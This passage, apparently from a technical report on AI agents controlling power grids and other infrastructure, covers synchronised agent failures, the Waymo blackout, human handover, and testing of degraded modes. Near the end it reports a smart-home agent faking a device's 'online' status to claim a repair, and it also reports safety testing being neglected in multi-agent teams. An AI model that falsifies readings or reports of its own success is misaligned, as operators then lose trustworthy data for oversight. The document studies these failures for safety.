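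In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the same researchers ran an experiment closer to a recovery after an outage. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. One server could take six jobs but had just recovered, and an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Another could take two. Every agent saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server. With four of the five models, the agents then sent nearly every job there, so six jobs succeeded and the smaller server sat idle. With the fifth model, Gemini, the agents favoured the smaller server, and only about five jobs succeeded.

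Good news had led them all to act alike, just as a fault might. If all nine had chosen independently, using the best possible probabilities, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average, and a coordinator could have completed eight. Two of the models were tested again with one more round to finish their jobs, and they lost nothing by crowding together. Synchronised choices do the most harm when time or capacity is short, as it usually is in an emergency.

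The researchers also gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it. Two models improved to about 7.25 jobs, and two others hardly changed. One model did worse when every agent got the same number than when none got a number. Given a rule for turning the number into a choice of server, two of three models followed it exactly. A few lines of ordinary code would follow it every time, so it is better to make the random draw outside the model.

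### Agents that leave the problem to each other

Groups can also fail because too few members act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of agents that each served a different user and shared a limited resource. In one of its four settings, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget. As the group grew from four agents to 16, the percentage of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%.

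Letting agents message each other did not reliably help. In a simulated clinic where agents could leave notes on patients' records, four of the five models did at least as well without direct messages. An agreed order of priority helped more. When agents competed to get software changes through a queue before a deadline, the group delivered about 80% of the achievable value. This rose to 97% when there was a lead agent and every agent knew the order and which change to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

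In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, worked toward a common goal. They built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for software written by a single agent. On a different task, recommending news without misinformation, the same model's team was only 3 points worse on safety.

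Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix the harmful results they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap across the models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and to give every agent a written safety specification.

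A grid could have the same problem if fifty substation agents each kept their own feeders within limits but none added up the total across all fifty. An operator can assign one controller or person to track that total. But all fifty substations then depend on that lead, so each needs a safe way to continue if the lead stops responding.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to infrastructure. None of these experiments included a power grid, and most gave the agents far more similar information than agents at different substations would have. Different local readings might keep real agents from reacting in the same way, at least until one alarming message outweighs those readings. The results also depend heavily on the model and the wording. Ezaki and colleagues found that one rephrasing of the road warning weakened its effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. *Systemic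 Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a power grid in which trading agents copy each other, but this is a hypothetical scenario for identifying risks, and the paper does not measure them.

The experiments are good evidence that agents can synchronise, or all hold back, without anyone having programmed them to, and that is reason enough to test the agents in a fleet together. Operators cannot use the experiments to estimate how often this would happen or how many megawatts would move. The evidence on identical fixed settings, from South Australia and Virginia, is much stronger because it comes from real grids.

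### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Turns one jump into a gradual rise | Slower service; unsuitable for equipment that must act within seconds |
| Growing retry intervals | Reduce the load on a service that is down | Controllers discover late that it has recovered |
| Ramp limits | Make each device change its output gradually | Slow down helpful changes as well |
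| Admission control | Lets a service refuse work it cannot finish in time | Someone must rank the callers, and those refused need a fallback |
| Staged reconnection | Brings users back in groups | The last group waits longest |
| Varied settings or models | Make devices act at different points | More versions to test; some devices act earlier than they need to |

Growing retry intervals work only when combined with randomness. If ten thousand controllers lose access to their model at the same time and wait 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds between attempts, they still all retry at the same moments. If each instead tries once, at a random moment, in every five-minute period, the provider receives about 33 requests a second. However, a controller may then not reconnect until almost ten minutes after the provider recovers, so its fallback has to last at least that long.

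A cap on retries would have kept the server in the earlier example working. If the agents may retry only one request in ten, the load cannot exceed 88 requests a second, and the server can handle 100. Admission control would also have worked. If the server discards requests older than 10 seconds, it answers only those that agents are still waiting on, and it can clear these faster than new ones arrive. For infrastructure, though, the operator must also decide before an emergency which requests the server will refuse first. A request to shed load should go ahead of a request for tomorrow's forecast.

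Ramp limits and random delays both slow down devices that the grid needs to respond quickly. A battery that corrects the frequency has to respond within seconds, which is presumably why the British rule exempts chargers that provide response services. An operator can limit the size of the exempt group so that the grid could withstand all its members making the same mistake.

Staged reconnection matters most after a long blackout, because demand returns higher than it was before. Heaters and refrigerators normally take turns, but after hours without power they all start at once. Suppose 20 feeders normally draw 10 megawatts each, draw 20 for the first half-hour after reconnection, and share a supply of 240 megawatts. Reconnecting them all would require 400 megawatts and black them out again. In stages, the operator can restore everyone within an hour:

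| Time | Feeders already settled | Feeders just reconnected | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 12 | 240 megawatts |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 6 | 240 megawatts |
| 60 minutes | 18 | 2 | 220 megawatts |

A real plan would keep some supply in reserve. The first group should include the feeders that power radio sites, gas plants and anything else the grid needs for its own recovery. The plan would fail if each feeder's controller reconnected when it measured a normal frequency, since all 20 would measure the same frequency and reconnect together. Large users need an agreed pace too, and NERC recommends that grid operators write one into their agreements with data centres.

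Varied settings would have helped in Virginia. Suppose the sites that disconnected at the third dip had been divided into three equal groups, set to switch to backup power after three, four and five dips in a minute respectively. About 420 megawatts would have disconnected at the third dip and another 420 five seconds later. The last 420 would have stayed connected, because at most four of the six dips fell within any one minute. This works only if the equipment can tolerate the extra dips, and a longer series would still have disconnected all three groups.

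Using different models protects less than using different settings. Separately written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found, and in the road experiment the warning shifted GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in the same direction. Each additional model also needs its own testing and updates. An operator will probably gain more from having ordinary code choose and enforce a random delay, because this spreads the actions out even when every model gives the same answer.

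## Hand control to people in time

Random delays can keep a fleet from overwhelming a grid or a server, but the people behind the fleet need protection too. In many designs, a controller's last step is to send a request to staff, so a fault that affects every controller triggers all those requests at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city.

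### Seven thousand dark traffic signals

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

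The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

The city's account is harsher than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way. At 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes, firefighters at the burning substation had to move another of its cars so that more crews could get through. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Dispatchers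 trying to get cars moved were therefore waiting in one queue while the cars waited for staff in another.

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, presumably because refusing new passengers does not free cars that are already stuck. SFMTA concedes that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records.

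Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo stoppages during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is largely fair, but the software did contribute. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained that a car that loses contact with remote staff can drive on and find a place to pull over. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout did knock out mobile networks, but in its filing Waymo blames slow answers from remote staff. A car waiting for an answer still had a working connection, so it stayed at the dark junction instead of driving on to pull over.

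The driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) told the senator that if staff do not answer for any reason, its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is harder on city streets, because a car halfway into a crowded junction may have nowhere to go. The car would have to send its request early and pull over before the junction if the answer did not come in time.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

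Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

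Dispatchers had already had similar trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025. SFMTA reports that they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The city now wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them.

Two later disruptions in 2026 had other causes, so they are little evidence of whether the new blackout measures work. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor wrote that the manual overrides for public-safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo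 meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In each event, many cars needed help at once for a new reason, and measures designed for dark traffic signals do not address problems such as flooding.

### Staff as an upstream system

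Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour:

800 × 30 seconds = 24,000 seconds of work an hour, or 6.7 people

Fewer than seven of the 20 are busy, so the company looks overstaffed. If every car sends a request at the same moment, each person has 40 to answer, and the last car waits

40 × 30 seconds = 20 minutes

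A long blackout is worse than one burst of requests because the cars keep meeting dark signals. Suppose each car needs a confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving. The 20 staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so they need 20 minutes to get through all 800 cars. Each car therefore drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 10, and about 400 cars are blocking streets at any moment. Eliminating the queue would take nearly twice as many staff. If marking the region as blacked out halved the number of requests, the original 20 could just about keep up.

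Waymo cannot find this limit by studying normal days. It told Senator Markey that it plans staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage. Those figures predict demand well for a busy Friday evening, but they contain almost no information about demand during a blackout. Waymo (2026) reports having about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars need help and how often they need it at the same time. None of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

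The dependency map should therefore include human help, along with its capacity, its backup and a sign that it is no longer available. That sign should be how long requests wait for a response, because staff can be present and connected but far too busy to respond.

A controller can also ration its requests for help. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, ran a competition in which software agents controlled a simulated grid and could warn a human operator ahead of time when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used up part of a fixed budget that represented the operator's attention, so an agent that raised one at every small doubt would have none left for an emergency. Limiting alarms this way is sensible in training, but it relies on the agent's confidence, so an agent that is wrong but confident raises no alarm.

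### Adding up the minutes

A handover is the transfer of control from an AI controller to a person, or back. It takes five steps, and the equipment has to keep working until the last one is finished. If a transformer at the invented substation can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the handover has to finish within that time.

| Step | What has to happen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator hears the alarm and turns to it | 1 |
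| Understand | The operator checks the readings and what the agent has already done | 5 |
| Decide | The operator chooses which load to cut | 2 |
| Act | The operator sends the commands and checks that they arrived | 2 |
| Physical response | The load falls | 3 |
| Total | | 13 |

That leaves two minutes to spare. If the operator must first spend four minutes on another alarm, the total is 17 minutes and the transformer overheats. It also overheats if the agent spends five minutes retrying a failed tool before it asks for help. The limit on retries should therefore be based on this calculation. Here the agent may spend at most two minutes on its own attempts, unless it reduces the load meanwhile to gain time.

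In the Italian blackout of 2003, these steps took about four minutes longer than the time available to relieve the overloaded line. In Spain in 2025, the last 20 seconds were too short for operators to notice and understand the problem, let alone switch shunt reactors by hand. When a failure develops that fast, people can contribute only beforehand, by setting the limits within which automatic equipment acts.

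Software can shorten some steps more than others. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends changes to the grid's layout, projects their effects and leaves the choice to the operator. The assistant produces recommendations in under three seconds. In the transformer example, that might save most of the two minutes needed to decide, but the operator would still need five minutes to understand the situation. To shorten that step, the agent can keep a current handover note that lists what has failed, what the agent last changed and how many minutes remain. The agent has to write the note in advance because it cannot write one after losing its model.

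### Bainbridge's ironies

Five minutes may be too short for someone who has been watching a screen all day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time.

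Her central argument starts from the designer's motives. Designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These are the hardest ones. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation undermines both jobs:

- Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may be an inexperienced one when the alarm sounds.
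- People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results.
- Even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
- If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more information, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

The last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the largest investment in training.

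Bainbridge also objected to graceful degradation itself, because a slow decline is hard to notice. Human performance declines gradually under strain, and people often count that as an advantage over machines, but she thought designers should not copy it. "Automatic systems should fail obviously," she wrote. For example, it is hard to notice that a battery is saturated while it still holds the frequency steady.

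Her objection holds for silent degradation, but a controller can give up its functions one at a time and still report every loss. The operator then needs a display that shows the current degraded mode and how much reserve is left.

### Does the argument hold for people who work with AI?

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without the tool than with it. Because the tool made people worse at covering for its mistakes, its overall value depends on how often it fails and how serious a missed conflict would be.

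Loss of skill is harder to study than lapses in attention because it takes months to develop, and the clearest recent figures come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop. Finding a growth on a video is also a different skill from restoring a grid. Still, the decline appeared within months in experienced doctors, which is probably faster than many infrastructure operators would expect.

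Research on grid operators has concentrated on building AI assistants for them. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) sets out principles for an assistant that exchanges information with the operator, and calls for complete versions that researchers can test. The results of Marot and colleagues' competition and the three-second figure for the later assistant both describe the performance of software, not of operators. They show that an assistant can offer help in time, but not what happens to the person who receives it, which was Bainbridge's question.

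AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic under three divisions of authority: the AI advises and a person decides, the person and the AI learn from each other, or the AI acts on its own. Its simulators of all three networks would suit a direct test of Bainbridge's argument. Operators could work with an assistant for several weeks, then lose it without warning during a difficult event, while a comparison group that had never had the assistant faced the same event. Comparing people who have a working assistant with people who have none would miss the loss of skill, which appears only when the assistant is gone.

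### Ukraine, 2015: restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The main public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American utilities.

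The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They damaged the software of devices that passed commands to the substations, erased data on the companies' computers and flooded a call centre with calls. Operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations to do it by hand, restoring supply within about six hours. *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Zetter, 2016) reported that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating some breakers manually.

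The crews could do this partly because the breakers themselves were undamaged and had local controls that worked without the network. The rest of the national grid was still running, so there was a supply to reconnect. The crews also knew how to do the work, and there were enough of them for the number of sites. For example, 10 crews that each restore one substation an hour can restore 30 substations in three hours.

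Some newer grids have lost part of this ability. Zetter noted that many American utilities lack manual backups, so a similar attack there could take longer to repair. Even where every breaker can still be operated by hand, the same 10 crews would need 300 hours to visit 3,000 small sites, and no crew could visit the hundreds of thousands of cars and heaters in a virtual power plant. Closing a breaker by hand restores a connection but does not keep supply and demand in balance every second. A grid that relies on software for that balance needs local automatic control to continue while the crews work.

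Before an operator removes a manual control to save money, it should count the sites that crews would have to visit, the people who know how to operate them, and the hours that the batteries at each site will last. If the batteries last eight hours and the visits take 300 hours, manual operation is not a usable fallback for most of the sites.

### Ways to divide control

| Design | What happens if nobody answers | Where it suits | Main weakness |
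|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm each action | The controller waits | Rare actions that are hard to undo | A surge of requests stops everything |
| Act unless vetoed | The controller acts | Actions where delay is the greater danger | People approve by silence what they have not checked |
| Hand over a region | The region stays in its last agreed mode | One cause affects many devices in one place | One mistake affects the whole region |
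| Hand over a function | The remaining functions continue | The AI has lost one ability but not the others | Person and AI may undo each other's changes |

Suppose an agent proposes 20 actions an hour and an operator needs two minutes to check each one, or 40 minutes in total. In a storm the agent proposes 60 an hour, and the operator can check only 30. The other 30 wait if each action needs confirmation, but under a veto rule the agent carries them out unless the operator stops them, so they go unchecked. The rule for each action should depend on whether delaying it or carrying it out unchecked would do less harm. A veto rule suits slowing car charging, while actions on the few power lines whose loss could start a cascade need confirmation.

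Operators also need enough time to use a veto. In the transformer example, the operator takes eight minutes to notice, understand and decide, so a 30-second window would leave them responsible for an outcome they could not control. Legal duties of human oversight do not give the operator more time.

Handing staff one decision for a whole region works well against surges. In the queue example, suppose the 800 cars are spread over 16 districts, and one member of staff needs five minutes to check camera views and confirm that a district's signals are dark. Sixteen people could then answer for all the cars in five minutes, instead of the 20 that individual answers would take. However, one wrong decision would mislead about 50 cars. Each decision should also expire, so that cars do not treat a district as dark after its signals come back.

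A person may take over one function, such as deciding the order in which feeders are reconnected, while the AI keeps regulating voltage. Every setting then needs exactly one owner at a time, and both the person and the AI must be able to see who that is. Otherwise they can keep reversing each other's changes, as the two mobile-network agents did.

People on the spot sometimes need control as well. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters blocked by a driverless car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone. If staff cannot move the car remotely, the firefighters may get control and drive it away. During a surge, speaking to the company depends on the same overloaded staff. Letting firefighters take over locally, for example with a key that only emergency services hold, would remove that dependence, though the company would have to protect the key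 from theft.

None of these designs helps much if the person has forgotten how to run the equipment. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a related idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and they missed many of its failures. Some of them then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed. The experiment shows that a short period of manual work restores attention, but its three half-hour sessions were too short to test whether manual work preserves skills over years.

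Scheduled manual running need not take much time away from AI control. If 12 operators take turns running a grid area without the AI for two hours each a month, people are in control for 24 of about 720 hours, or 3% of the time. Operators can do this on calm days and leave the automatic protection on. But they won't learn to handle a cascade on calm days, and Bainbridge recommended simulators for that. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies as well as responses to particular alarms.

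## Test the degraded modes and judge the results

Testers have to remove an AI grid controller's inputs on purpose, mostly in simulation, and measure how much power customers lose. These tests can estimate how many customers would lose power if the controller lost its readings on the worst evening of the year, and whether an ordinary controller would do any better. A drill on a calm day can't answer those questions, though it can show that operators still know how to run a grid area by hand.

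### Measuring the loss

The first measure to calculate is the share of critical demand served, which is the critical demand that still has power divided by all critical demand. Suppose an area draws 10 megawatts, including 2 for its critical loads, a hospital and a water pumping station. A controller that keeps 8 megawatts connected serves 80% of total demand, but none of the critical demand if it disconnected the hospital and the pumping station.

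Over a whole event, the share served usually falls, stays low for a while and then climbs back. Engineers call this shape the resilience trapezoid. Its depth is the largest loss, and its length is the time from the first loss to full recovery. The time to recover is the final slope alone. The area combines depth and length in one number, which is convenient but can mislead, as two invented controllers show:

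| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Lowest share served | 60% | 40% |
| Time at the lowest share | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to recover | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Total length | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Area, in percentage-point hours | 180 | 180 |

Each slope counts for half its duration, so A's area is 40 × (½ + 3 + 1) and B's is 60 × (½ + 2 + ½). The areas are equal, but a hospital with five hours of generator fuel would be better off with B. A water company that can maintain pressure with half its pumps would be better off with A. The designer should therefore set a separate limit for each measure. Testers should also record the order of disconnection, because a graph of total demand looks the same whether the car chargers or the homes were disconnected first.

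### The same event without the AI

To judge whether an AI controller damps or amplifies a failure, the operator should compare it with the conventional controller that would otherwise do the job, facing the same fault, weather and demand. The comparison takes four runs of each event, as in this invented example:

| Energy customers did not receive | All inputs working | Data link lost |
|---|---|---|
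| Conventional controller | 20 megawatt-hours | 30 megawatt-hours |
| AI controller | 8 megawatt-hours | 45 megawatt-hours |

With its link, the AI controller saves 12 megawatt-hours. Without it, the AI controller loses 15 more than the conventional one. If the link fails in a share f of events, the AI controller does better on average only if

12 × (1 − f) > 15 × f

which means f must be below 44%. That is an easy condition for ordinary faults, but in a long blackout that drains the radio sites, f may be close to 100%. An average over all events would hide this, so the results for each column should stay separate.

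The table also shows how much a fallback would help. If the AI controller handed control to the conventional one as soon as it lost the link, its loss in that column would drop from 45 to about 30, and the operator would no longer need to know f.

### From one lost input to a live drill

The invented substation agent has seven upstream systems, from its power supply to its repair staff. A sensible order of tests goes from the easiest failures to diagnose to the hardest:

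1. Remove one input. There are seven to try, each on a quiet night, at peak demand and with a line already out of service. Some of the failures should come halfway through an action, when the agent has opened one switch and not yet closed the next.
2. Remove several. Seven inputs make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. The ones to try first share a cause on the dependency map, such as the radio site and the staff's phones, which both stop if feeder 3 loses power.
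3. Delay or corrupt the inputs. Deliver readings five minutes late, freeze one meter, replace another's value with zero, or substitute a fluent wrong answer for the model's reply.
4. Fail the fallback. Disable the local controller before the agent needs it, and check whether the equipment's own protection still leaves it in a safe state and whether anyone finds out.
5. Run a live drill, on a small area, with staff who do not know which input will fail and a supervisor who can stop the exercise.

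Every test run should end by restoring the inputs, since a controller can keep working without them and then fail when the backlog of old messages arrives.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, recommends a similar progression in equipment. Operators start with infrastructure built for testing, move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then test in production.

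Simulation has to supply most of the runs. If a controller passes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. A monthly drill produces only 24 results in two years, which can show at best that the rate is below about 12%. Drills are still worth running because they expose what the simulation left out, such as a flat battery or a telephone number that no longer works.

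Tests of degraded modes also need to last long enough. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and a two-hour drill is too short to check them. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) takes the figure from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*.

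### Learned controllers on simulated grids

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. Each episode began with one or two outages. The controller could then do nothing, shift output between generators or reconnect a line. For each option, a neural network predicted the next five steps. The controller chose the option with the lowest predicted risk of total failure, breaking ties by the risk of a cascade and then by the heaviest line load. After acting, it observed the grid and planned again.

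To train the network, they replayed 2,860 moments from simulated emergencies, with an average of eight different options for each. Everything else stayed the same between replays, so the network could learn what difference the action made. On 90 new episodes, the results were:

| | No action | Learned controller | Planner using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a cascade | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
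| Episodes in which the grid failed | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Average automatic line disconnections | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Average actions taken | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The planner in the last column tried each option in the simulator itself, so its predictions were perfect. The learned controller nearly matched the planner's results with half as many actions. Five of the 90 grids failed during the first outage, before any controller could act, and these account for nearly half of the learned controller's 11 failures.

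Its actions also caused no failure in the 42 episodes that would have ended well without it. That is encouraging, but the true rate of such failures could still be about 7%.

One episode suggests how much the controller relies on accurate readings. When a line was carrying 180% of its limit, the controller reconnected another line, the only one of eight options that prevented a cascade. The network had predicted that the heaviest load would still be 173% afterwards, but it fell to 87%. The predicted load for this option was only 1.4 percentage points lower than for the next best, while the network's average error five steps ahead was 3.7. The network's separate predictions of failure and cascade may have distinguished the options more clearly. If they did not, a slightly wrong meter reading could have changed the choice.

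The test overstates the controller's benefit in two ways. Real operators would act during a failure, so the gain over existing practice would be smaller than the gap between 51.1% and 7.8%. The test also assumes that a line can always be reconnected, but a storm may have broken it, or an automatic device may block the reconnection, as happened in Switzerland in 2003.

Sami and colleagues gave their controller a riskier tool, disconnecting lines, on larger grids. They trained it on 400 cascades and tested it on 100 others for each grid. Compared with no control, their best version achieved these reductions:

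| Grid | Lines lost | Load lost |
|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 16% | 28% |
| 57 nodes | 21% | 25% |
| 118 nodes | 15% | 5% |

The gains are smaller than Liu and Tian's, and on the largest grid customers hardly benefited. The simpler policies in the same test are more informative about degradation. On the two smaller grids, disconnecting lines at random made cascades about 25% larger and made customers lose about 20% more load than they did with no control. A fixed rule, which always disconnected the line whose removal should disturb the others least, increased lost load by 78% on the 57-node grid. Cascade size includes the lines that the policy itself disconnects, which explains part of the growth in cascades but not the extra lost load.

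Random switching amplified the failure. It is the closest these tests come to a controller that has lost its data, although a controller with frozen or scrambled readings would not choose entirely at random. A controller allowed to disconnect lines should therefore lose that permission as soon as its readings become doubtful.

### A language-model agent that repairs grids

GridDebugAgent, the grid-repair agent built by Rojas and colleagues, also did worse on larger grids. Its 39 test scenarios, 13 on each of three grids, cover lost lines, voltage problems, overloads and cases in which the power-flow calculation finds no solution. It fully repaired 8 of the 13 on a 14-node grid, 6 on a 30-node grid and 3 on a 57-node grid. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5, and some runs on the larger grids reached the 50-round limit. A time limit in an emergency would have the same effect.

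Partial repairs had some value. Across all the scenarios, the number of exceeded limits fell from 497 to 237. Rojas and colleagues counted these by recalculating the power flow after the agent had finished, so an agent could not improve its result by reporting success. Every test of a language-model agent should likewise check the outcome independently of the agent's report.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably repair more cases. The agent also had its solver and data throughout. A language model with neither a solver nor a second attempt repaired only 3 of the 39 cases. This gives some indication of how much worse the agent would do without its solver, but the lack of a second attempt may also have lowered the result. Cutting off the solver after the agent's first few actions would be a better test, because the agent would then have to decide whether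 to continue, undo its changes or stop.

### Nine language models in a home without power

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) followed agents through a whole power cut. Each agent had more than 90 tools for running a home through Home Assistant, a widely used program for controlling household devices. The devices were simulated and included critical ones, such as medical equipment and heating. The home could also draw on an electric car's battery.

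The agents had three jobs, which match the parts of the resilience trapezoid. Before the power cut, they had to charge the car. During it, they had to keep critical devices running without draining the battery, since the family might need 30% of its charge to evacuate. Afterwards, they had to restore devices that came back in random states, some switched off or with the wrong settings, starting with the critical ones.

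The researchers tested nine models with two prompts each. They wrote one prompt themselves, and a program called GEPA produced the other by revising it after practice on other simulated homes. The warning came four hours ahead, one hour ahead or not at all. Each combination ran 15 times with different faults, delays and starting charges:

9 models × 2 prompts × 3 warning times × 15 = 810 runs

With the researchers' own prompt, the averages over all warning times were:

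| Model | Critical demand met | Battery left at the end | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | 15% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 84% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 8% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 9% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 7% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 7% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 93% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93% | 6% | 20% |

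The models hardly differed in how much critical demand they met but differed greatly in repairs, so most of them would have scored about the same if the test had stopped when the power returned. Warning time also made a large difference. Three models kept an average of more than 30% in the battery when they had four hours' notice, but no model kept more than 7% without notice.

These are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. But small models are the ones a household or a substation could run on its own computer when the internet fails. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a home computer. If that computer drew 300 watts for ten hours, it would use 3 kilowatt-hours, or 5% of a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery.

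### How the agents went wrong

Some agents did nothing. One running on gpt-oss-20b had four hours' warning and reported, "Nothing was wrong. No fixes were needed." Another, on gpt-oss-120b, recommended charging the car but did not do it because it failed to find a tool on its list. GPT-5 nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and began writing a bug report.

Other agents took harmful actions. One switched off a fridge that its data marked as critical. In the most troubling case, a television plug had not reconnected, and GPT-5 mini sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online", then read that status back as proof that the repair had worked. This matters little for a television, but a substation agent that did the same with a circuit breaker would give every other program and operator false data. A controller should not have permission to change the readings people use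 to judge it, and the test should take its results from a separate source.

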